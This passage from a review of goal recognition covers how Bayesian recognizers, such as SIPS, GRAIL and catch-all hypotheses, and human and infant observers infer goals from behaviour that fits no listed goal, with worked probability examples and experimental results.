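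Researchers could test the closed-set assumption with the existing data by deleting the true goal from each list. They would also have to change the scoring, because recognizers are usually scored on whether they find the true goal, which would no longer be listed. Under the usual scoring, a recognizer that spread its probability evenly would score the same as one that was certain of a wrong goal, although a robot could act far more safely on the first answer.

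## Can a wider set of plans and goals explain the behaviour?

A recognizer that discards the watering gets no information from it. An observer can instead assume that everything the person did belongs to some plan for some goal, and enlarge the hypothesis set until it includes that plan and goal.

### Agents who look only a few steps ahead

The goal of making tea got a likelihood of zero when the kettle blew the fuse, although someone who wanted tea could have blown it by not thinking ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* allows for such mistakes by modelling agents that search for a plan only up to a limit, carry out the partial plan, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Such an agent can walk into a dead end that a longer search would have revealed.

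Suppose an electric heater is running in the kitchen, so that using the kettle will blow the fuse, and three people in ten don't foresee this. The probability that the person fills the kettle and blows the fuse is then 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 if the goal is tea and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 if it is soup. With equal priors, the posterior for tea is 0.8, the same as before the fuse blew.

The limit varies at random and averaged 38 states per search in most of the experiments. The search is also slightly random, choosing the next state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$, where $f(s,g)$ is the estimated total cost of reaching goal $g$ through $s$. With γ = 0.1, the value in those experiments, a state that adds 1 to the cost is about 22,000 times less likely to come next than one on the best route. The model is therefore good at explaining detours that look like progress to a short-sighted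 planner. Watering a plant doesn't bring a person closer to making tea, so it remains extremely improbable.

### Tracking many guesses

The observer cannot add up the probabilities of all the partial plans the agent might have made. The paper's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), approximates the sum with a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a simulated agent pursuing it.

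1. Draw the particles' goals from the prior, and give every particle the same weight.
2. At each new observation, let every simulated agent take its next step. If its plan has run out, run the limited search again to extend it.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation given the simulated agent's state.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, resample. This means drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.
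5. After resampling, try changing the goals and plans of the particles, a step called rejuvenation.

The posterior for a goal is the share of the total weight that its particles hold.

The third step could easily produce zeros, since a simulated agent rarely follows the real one exactly. The algorithm avoids this by assuming that observations are slightly inaccurate. On a grid, the assumed error has a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a particle one square from the observed position keeps about a 3,000th of the weight it would have had at that position.

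Resampling can also wrongly eliminate a goal. If all the particles for tea disappear in one round, tea has probability zero from then on, even if the person then makes a cup. Rejuvenation, which proposes two types of change, can bring the goal back. One type proposes a goal that seems close to the person's current position and simulates a new history for it. The other finds a moment near the point where the simulated path and the real one diverge, and replans from there. An acceptance rule compares how well the old and new versions explain the observations, and corrects for how likely the algorithm was to propose each. The proposed goals all come from the observer's original list, so rejuvenation cannot add a goal that was missing from it.

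### Dead ends and detours

One test domain is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one run, the agent uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, before collecting two more keys it needs, and can then reach none of the gems. SIPS identifies blue as the most likely goal when the agent turns towards that door, and still does after the failure. A recognizer adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's method ends up giving all three gems the same probability, including a red one it had already ruled out. In another failed run, the agent can still reach the yellow gem, so this recognizer infers that yellow was the goal.

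The accuracy figures are less favourable to SIPS. The table shows results halfway through inefficient runs in four domains.

| Domain | True goal ranked first: SIPS | Planning baseline | Probability of true goal: SIPS | Planning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 50% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 75% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Block words (5) | 90% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
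| Intrusion (20) | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The baseline ranks the true goal first more often than SIPS in three of the four domains, though only by a tiny margin in Taxi. SIPS had an advantage because the runs came from the same kind of limited planner that it assumes, with the same settings. But most of these domains don't allow irreversible failures, and the baseline needed up to 30 times as much computation per step. The researchers also left rejuvenation out of these tests because it is hard to tune, although they say it is necessary for badly flawed plans.

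The evidence that SIPS handles failure well comes mainly from a few hand-picked examples. In a small pilot study, people judged the agent's goal in ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. SIPS's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model in which agents plan perfectly but choose actions with softmax noise.

### Three kinds of mistake

Short-sighted planning is only one kind of mistake. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, the step may have been a slip, but if they turn back at the bus stop, they probably forgot to plan for the keys. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues give this example in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, which adds mistaken actions and mistaken goals to the SIPS model. A mistaken action is a random departure from the plan, much like contamination at each step. A mistaken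 goal is a temporary confusion, such as spelling a word wrongly.

In one of their tests, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "cower" but builds "cwoer" and later corrects it. People recognized the word as soon as all its letters were in the stack, and so did the model. A softmax model gave equal probability to "cower" and "power" until the very last step, because it has no notion of a misspelling. (Orseau and colleagues' triangle also changed its goal partway, but to another balloon on the list. Here the temporary goal is a corrupted version of the original.)

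The model's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.88 in the gem maze, with 18 participants, and at 0.89 in the block task, with 27. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers adjusted the model's settings separately for each run to match people's answers. They did the same for the simpler models, so the comparison between models is fair. The full model did best overall, but models with only action noise did slightly better in the maze when the agent's mistakes were slips.

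The range of plans is now much wider, but the observer in the block task still chose from five words. Alanqary and colleagues explicitly leave aside how people come up with the possible goals.

### Learning the plans from examples

GRAIL, the method that learns an agent's habits from examples, widens the set of plans without a theory of mistakes. Elhadad and colleagues train a separate policy $\pi_g$ for each candidate goal, and the simplest version copies whatever the agent in the examples did in each state. The recognizer then scores each goal by how far the policy's actions lie from the observed ones:

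$$\text{score}(g) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \right\rVert^2$$

Suppose the program represents an action in the kitchen as ten numbers, with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for the others, and a policy as ten probabilities. After the kettle, the tea and soup policies both give probability 1 to an action other than watering the plant. Tea then scores −1 and soup −1.375, so tea has the higher score. One action can add at most 2 to the sum of errors, so no single action can permanently rule out a goal.

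In another test, an agent walked to one of two corners of a grid. It always went north and then east to the first corner, and east and then south to the second, although other routes were just as short. Given 20 to 40% of a walk, every version of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, while a recognizer trained by trial and error to reach the corners had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5. The test was easy for anyone who knew the agent's usual routes, because its first direction showed which corner it was heading for.

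GRAIL always picks the goal with the highest score, even if every score is very low. Elhadad and colleagues name the closed set of goals as its first limitation. Their experiments used at most six goals, and the training time grows in proportion to the number of goals.

### Goals that the behaviour suggests

People seem to come up with possible goals for others as they watch them act. If somebody walks to the kitchen, an observer will think of a snack or a cup of tea long before a goal that has nothing to do with kitchens. In their block-stacking experiment, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model this as guessing and checking. After each action, their program proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics on which letters tend to follow one another in English. It then uses inverse planning to check whether someone who wanted to spell each word would have acted as the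 agent did.

For example, suppose somebody puts the letter I on top of N and K, which suggests the word "pink". Next they put T on top of P. I, N and K still suggest "pink", but a person who wanted that word would be unlikely to cover the P, so the probability of "pink" drops.

Proposing goals on the basis of the behaviour risks counting the evidence twice, once when the behaviour brings a word to mind and again when the program checks the word against it. The algorithm prevents this by giving each newly proposed goal the weight

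$$w(g) = \frac{P(g,\ \text{plans},\ \text{behaviour})}{Q(g \mid \text{behaviour})}$$

The numerator combines the goal's prior with how well it explains all the behaviour so far, and $Q$ is the probability that the program proposes the goal. Suppose "pink" and "link" have equal priors and explain the behaviour equally well, but the program proposes "pink" 80% of the time and "link" 20%. Their relative weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. In 1,000 proposals, "pink" appears 800 times and "link" 200 times on average, which gives each a total weight of 1,000 and makes them equally probable. But with only two proposals, there is a 64% chance that both are "pink" and "link" is missing.

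In the experiment, 100 people each watched 8 of 16 animated scenarios and typed as many guesses as they liked, removing any that no longer seemed likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared people's guesses with three models, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The combined model scored 0.35 with just two samples, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over all the words and at most 0.32 for proposals without checking. Guesses from two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so none of the models fully captures how people guess.

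Those differences are small. Better evidence that people check their guesses comes from scenarios like the "pink" example, designed so that some obvious completions made no sense given the agent's actions. In these scenarios, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than proposals alone. In other scenarios, the first few actions suggested a misleading word, and people were slow to abandon it. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses, mostly from people who added guesses but never removed any. They regarded this as a failure to follow the instructions, but some of those people may not have been checking their guesses. If so, excluding them would make the remaining participants look more like the model.

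The combined model can add a word that wasn't among its earlier hypotheses, but the word still needs a nonzero prior. The researchers took their words from a dictionary for word games. A surname that isn't in the dictionary has a prior of zero, so no proposal can give it a positive weight.

### A hypothesis for everything else

In a 1962 discussion, reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015), the statistician George Barnard told his colleague Leonard Savage that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. He argued that this is a problem for Bayesians because probabilities add up to one only if they cover all the possibilities.

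The hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true, called a catch-all, covers the remaining possibilities. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed it in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian to keep an open mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a patient whose symptoms may come from a listed disease or an unknown one. When researchers discover a new disease, it becomes a hypothesis of its own, and the catch-all then covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

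The catch-all's likelihood is hard to state. To work out how probable the watering is if the person wants neither tea nor soup, the observer would have to average over goals that nobody has thought of. Suppose tea and soup each have a prior of 0.45, the catch-all has 0.1, and 5% of the actions under tea and soup are random, as before. The posterior of the catch-all after the kettle and the plant then depends almost entirely on a number that the observer has to make up:

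| Likelihood of the behaviour under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all | Probability of tea, if it is tea or soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.80 |

Without the noise, the catch-all gets a posterior of 1 if its likelihood is positive, as wandering did. But we still can't tell whether the person wants something else or wants nothing.

Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, also leave its likelihood unspecified. In the "silent" version of their method, the observer reports only probabilities that assume the truth is on the current list, like those in the last column. They accept that this observer never gives the probability of tea without that assumption.

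### Adding a goal late

Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone starts to consider a possibility that they had previously overlooked. Bayes' rule does not cover this, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses that are already on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second rule. The new hypothesis receives a share $p$ of the prior probability on the enlarged list, and the old ones shrink in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. The observer then applies the old evidence to all of them. For a new goal $h$ and an old goal $g$,

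$$\frac{P(h \mid o)}{P(g \mid o)} = \frac{p\;P(o \mid h)}{(1-p)\;P(g)\;P(o \mid g)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the prior that $g$ had on the old list.

In one example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for a dirty one, so with equal priors the inspector is almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If this hypothesis has the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen, so she was almost certain only because she had not considered it.

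An equal prior is high for the new hypothesis. If she would have said before testing that one batch of strips in a thousand is contaminated, the posterior probability of contamination is 0.86, and almost all of the remaining probability is for a dirty kitchen. She has to set this prior as if she hadn't seen the results. If she uses the posterior of 0.86 as her prior and applies the same five positive tests again, she counts them twice and gets 0.99995.

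The method doesn't tell the observer when to look for new hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn remark that people typically look for them when the evidence has a very low likelihood under every hypothesis on the list. A trajectory with probability zero under every candidate goal is the extreme case.

### Goals made to fit

An observer who may add goals at any time can keep adding ones that fit all the behaviour seen so far. If the truth is on a fixed, countable list of hypotheses, an ordinary Bayesian almost surely converges on it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, an endless supply of false hypotheses fitted to past data can prevent this convergence, even when the truth is on the list.

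Suppose the person in the kitchen is wandering, and picks each action at random from ten options. After ten actions, wandering has a likelihood of one in ten billion. A new goal, to perform exactly those ten actions and then a particular eleventh, has a likelihood of 1. With a prior of one in a thousand, this goal is ten million times as probable as wandering. It will probably fail to predict the eleventh action, but somebody can then propose another goal that fits all eleven.

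Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy gives a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. They set its likelihood for past data equal to the probability of those data under the observer's old list, and they also limit its prior. The inspector would then start with a probability of 0.001 for contaminated strips and would need five more positive tests to reach 0.76, which is slow given how well contamination explains the first five. The remedy also fails completely after an exact zero. The watering had probability zero under the kitchen observer's old list, so its likelihood under any new goal would also be zero, and Bayes' rule would again give 0/0.

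A prior that favours simple goals is another defence. It gives a goal that consists of ten particular actions a prior of about one in ten billion, which cancels the goal's advantage over wandering, just as it did for sequences of two actions. (Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, this works only if the observer keeps the model of planning fixed.)

But a low prior doesn't keep a goal's posterior low if tea and soup are the only other hypotheses and both have a likelihood of zero. Even a goal with a prior of one in a million then gets a posterior of 1. If the model assumes that 5% of actions are random, tea and soup become likely enough for the prior to matter, and the same goal gets a posterior of about 1 in 3,000, even if it predicts the behaviour perfectly.

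A goal fitted only slightly to the behaviour is harder to judge. Suppose the person follows the tea plan for seven actions but waters the plant straight after filling the kettle. This may have been a slip, or the person may have wanted to water the plant at that moment as well as make tea. If one tea-maker in ten has an extra wish of this kind, and these wishes are spread evenly over ten actions and eight possible moments, this particular wish has a prior probability of 1 in 800, and a slip is nearly four times as probable. If the person does the same thing on the next visit, a lasting wish explains both visits and is about 50 times as probable as two slips.

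## What do people conclude from behaviour they cannot explain?

When no listed goal explains what an agent does, an observer can keep its earlier beliefs, decide that the agent has no goal, or think of a new goal. Psychologists have studied which of these responses people have, in experiments with adults and with infants less than a year old.

### A jump over nothing

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. The researchers repeated it until the infants lost interest, then took the block away. In one new scene the small circle went straight to the large one, and in another it jumped as before. Infants generally look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times.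 In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) found the same effect at 9 months but not at 6.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) also describes infants who first saw a slightly different animation. The block stood behind the small circle, so the circle jumped over nothing. These infants later looked about equally long at the jump and the straight path.

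Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, got a similar result with another test. Thirty-two infants watched a red block take a detour to an object. For half of them, a wall made the detour necessary. The object then moved to the other side of the screen and a new object took its place. Infants who had seen the wall looked for 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one, as if they expected it to keep its goal. For infants who had seen no wall, the times were 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also differed significantly, which does not follow just from finding a clear effect in one group and none in the other.

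*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) proposes that infants accept an outcome as an action's goal if and only if the action seems the best available way to reach it. This rule is very close to Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 filter, which allows only optimal plans. If reaching the large circle is the only candidate goal, a jump with no obstacle in the way rules it out and leaves no goal.

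But equal looking times don't show that the infants reached that conclusion. An infant who thinks the circle has no goal has no reason to expect either path, and neither does one who thinks it has a goal but can't tell which. The result fits the kitchen observer who gets 0/0 and the one who is certain that the person is wandering equally well.

An infant could also be unsure what to expect without using a strict filter. Suppose the infant initially gives a probability of 0.8 to the circle wanting to reach the large one and 0.2 to it having no goal. If a pointless jump has a likelihood of 0.02 with the goal and 0.1 without it, the probability of the goal falls to 0.44. The infant would then have little idea what to expect, although neither likelihood was zero.

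### Competence, predictability and hidden reasons

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, agree that infants who saw the pointless jump attributed no goal, but disagree that the infants were judging rationality. On their account, infants expect a thing with a goal to be able to adjust its movements when conditions change, as a pursuer turns left when its target does. They object that if only rational things could have goals, there could be no irrational agents. They also point out that no theory predicts which paths infants will accept. Examples include a ball that jumps higher than necessary or somersaults on the way, and a person who walks backwards to the door.

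Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, argue against the idea that infants simply need signs that a thing is alive. They point out that the circle that jumped over nothing had plenty of these signs. It started by itself, changed direction, and expanded and contracted in turn with the other circle. Their own experiment removed such signs. Forty-two 12-month-olds saw another circle knock the small one into motion, after which it flew just over a block whose height varied. When the block was gone, the infants still looked longer at the old curved path than at a straight one. So an efficient path can suggest a goal even when something else visibly pushed the object.

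The finding that infants expect agents to act efficiently has held up well. In *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025), 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer at an unnecessary detour than at a direct path. The data were 324 times as probable if infants expect efficiency as if they don't (a Bayes factor of 324). However, the experiment tested what infants expect of an agent with a goal, not what they conclude about one that moves inefficiently from the start.

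In other situations, infants seem to find inefficient behaviour meaningful. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), infants watched a woman light a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 27% of the infants copied the head movement if she had been using both hands to hold a blanket around herself, compared with 75% if her hands had been free. (The paper gives group sizes of 14 and 13, but these percentages fit groups of 15 and 12.) Gergely and colleagues suggest that the infants who saw her free hands thought she must have a reason for using her head.

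In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues instead attribute such results to perceptual distraction. But some infants had noticed the head movement. Of the 11 who saw the woman's hands occupied and didn't copy her, six pointed at her when they got the lamp, often smiling or giggling.

What people conclude also depends on whether somebody else copies the behaviour. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (Bas and Mascaro, 2023), 15-month-olds watched two characters move through a maze, one by the shortest route and the other by a needlessly long one. If a third character had only watched these two, infants looked longer when it later approached the inefficient character (17.5 seconds) than when it approached the efficient one (10.1 seconds). If the third character had followed both along their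 routes, infants looked longer when it approached the efficient character (21.4 seconds) than the inefficient one (14.0 seconds). The infants apparently took copying a pointless route as a sign of a social bond.

Bas and Mascaro caution that infants may have noticed that the long route was unpredictable without judging it inefficient. This explanation is less plausible for the circle that jumped over nothing, because it jumped every time.

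### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed adults a cartoon character, Tim, making movements with no obvious purpose. Tim jumped, slid to the left and back, jumped, slid to the right and back, and then repeated the first part. The adults described Tim's intention in their own words.

The researchers varied efficiency and intentionality separately. In one version they added coloured balls and boxes, so that the same movements sorted the balls by colour. In another, Tim was asleep while a machine pushed and lifted him along the same path. In a third experiment, a character holding a star jumped towards a box with a star on it and, in some versions, away again.

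| What participants saw | Looks intentional | Efficient for an outside goal | Said the movement was the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim sorting balls | Yes | Yes | 0 of 26 |
| The same movements in an empty space | Yes | No | 50 of 102 |
| The same, with new participants | Yes | No | 14 of 30 |
| The same, asleep and pushed by a machine | No | No | 0 of 30 |
| Jumps towards the box | Yes | Yes | 0 of 30 |
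| Jumps towards the box and away, in four versions | Yes | No | 10 to 13 of 30 in each |

Only 2 of the 102 people who first saw Tim in an empty space said he had no intention, and another 2 said they didn't know what he intended. About half gave answers such as "to jump, and then slide". A third named an outside goal, often imagining something that wasn't on the screen, such as a fence to jump over. A few said he was dancing or exercising.

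These answers also predicted what people expected next. Among those who thought the movement was the goal, 84% expected the left-right pattern to continue. Among those who had named an outside goal, 58% did, which is not reliably different from guessing. A movement goal of this kind therefore rules out some next moves, unlike a goal made to fit one exact sequence.

When Tim was asleep, 27 of the 30 participants said that his intention was to sleep. They concluded that he had a goal, but that it was unrelated to how he was moving. A recognizer that must explain every movement by a goal cannot reach this conclusion.

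When people found no outside goal for a movement, many of them came up with a new goal if the movement looked intentional, but nobody did if a machine was causing it. The first condition for inferring "no goal" is that no unlisted goal explains the behaviour. Adults seldom meet this condition because they think of such goals so readily.

Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. There are so many possible movement goals that each has a low prior. Suppose an observer gives an outside goal a prior of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among 100 movement goals, so that each has 0.001. If the outside goal predicts Tim's movements perfectly, it is 900 times as probable as the movement goal that matches them. If Tim would make those movements only by mistake while pursuing the outside goal, with probability 0.0001, the matching movement goal is about 11 times as probable as the outside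 goal. If a machine is visibly pushing Tim, the push explains his movements, so they provide no evidence for the movement goal.

Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret, to check whether people described the movements only because they had no other answer. Of 60 participants, 42 said that they didn't know or that there was no secret, and nobody said the movements were the secret. So people were willing to admit ignorance. But the researchers had first asked whether the movements were intentional, and then what the intention was. Someone who has just called a movement intentional can hardly answer "none", so the experiment probably underestimates how often people would think of "no goal" by themselves.

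The star experiment helps rule out simpler explanations. The share of people who inferred a movement goal rose from zero to a third as soon as the character turned back, and adding more jumps didn't consistently raise it. It also made no difference whether the character ended up where it had started. In these versions, 40 to 53% of participants still named an outside goal. Some thought the character was hesitating, or teasing the box.

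Schachner and Carey suggest that young infants may understand movement as a goal before they understand goals outside the movement itself. If so, infants who saw a pointless detour may have expected the detour to continue. Hernik and Southgate's results are only weak evidence for this. The infants who saw no wall looked a little longer when the block took a new path, and so did another group who saw a short wall (9.7 seconds, compared with 7.6).

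### Goals that nobody can reach

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* opens with a security guard who sees someone stop for a long time outside a locked conference room. The guard may infer that the person wants to go in but currently can't. The paper reports an experiment on how people use actions, pauses and the solvability of a goal to infer someone's goal. It used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small maze. The 95 participants included in the analysis first tried to solve 23 puzzles themselves, nine of which were impossible. They then saw puzzles with two marked squares and judged which square another player was trying to push the box to.

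Before the player had moved, people judged reachable goals slightly more likely. When only one of the two goals was reachable, they gave it an average probability of 0.59. They may have favoured easy goals in general, since their initial judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with a simple model based on the length of the shortest solution.

Once the player moved, whether a goal could be reached had little effect on people's judgments. On the maps designed to test the effect of actions, people at first gave the reachable goal a probability of 0.56. A move towards it raised this to 0.81, and a move towards the unreachable goal lowered it to 0.24. A recognizer that follows the zero-probability convention would rule out the unreachable goal in both cases, but people gave that goal 0.76 after a move towards it.

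They had good reason to. When they tried the impossible puzzles themselves, they took about 15 steps on average before they gave up. Anyone who has done this knows that a player can push a box towards a square it will never reach. (The experiment also reminded them repeatedly that some goals were impossible, so people who expect only solvable problems might judge differently.)

Pauses had a smaller effect. When one goal was easy and the other hard, the probability people gave the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 if the player made the key move quickly, but only to 0.75 after a long pause. In puzzles where a pause might have meant that the player was choosing between two routes, the pause made almost no difference (0.58 after a quick move and 0.56 after a slow one).

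The model that best matched people's judgments combined a preference for easy goals with a planner that looks only some way ahead, and it ignored pauses. The researchers added 0.025 to the probability of both goals, because otherwise a model that gave zero probability to an answer someone chose would have had an infinitely bad score.

### Are people right?

Most of these experiments can't show whether people's conclusions are correct. Tim and the jumping circle are drawings, so there is no true goal to compare the answers with. Csibra notes that people readily interpret triangles and circles moving on a screen as if they were people. This suggests that people attribute goals too easily, at least to shapes.

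The Sokoban experiment allows a rough check, because the same participants also played the game. On the maps that tested actions, 88% of their own moves went in the direction that the researchers had associated with the goal. If this rate is the same for reachable and unreachable goals, and the prior for the reachable goal is the participants' own 0.56, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.90 for the reachable goal after a move towards it and 0.85 for the unreachable goal after a move towards it. Participants answered 0.81 and 0.76, which is somewhat too cautious but far closer to the Bayesian values than a recognizer that gives the unreachable goal zero.

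Human judgments are also useful where nobody can check the answer, because they can supply the extra assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs. People have a lifetime of practice with one another, so an observer of people has reason to borrow their assumptions. An observer of insects or machines has less reason to do so.

The distinction between intentional and unintentional movement is probably the most useful to borrow. The kitchen observer receives only the words "water the plant", whether the person tipped the kettle deliberately or tripped and spilled it. Suppose a slip and an unlisted goal are equally probable, and a camera shows where the person was looking while pouring. If people look at the plant nine times in ten when they mean to water it and one time in ten when they spill water on it, seeing the person look at the plant raises the probability of an unlisted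 goal from 0.5 to 0.9. Seeing the person look elsewhere lowers it to 0.1, and tea and soup remain the better candidates.
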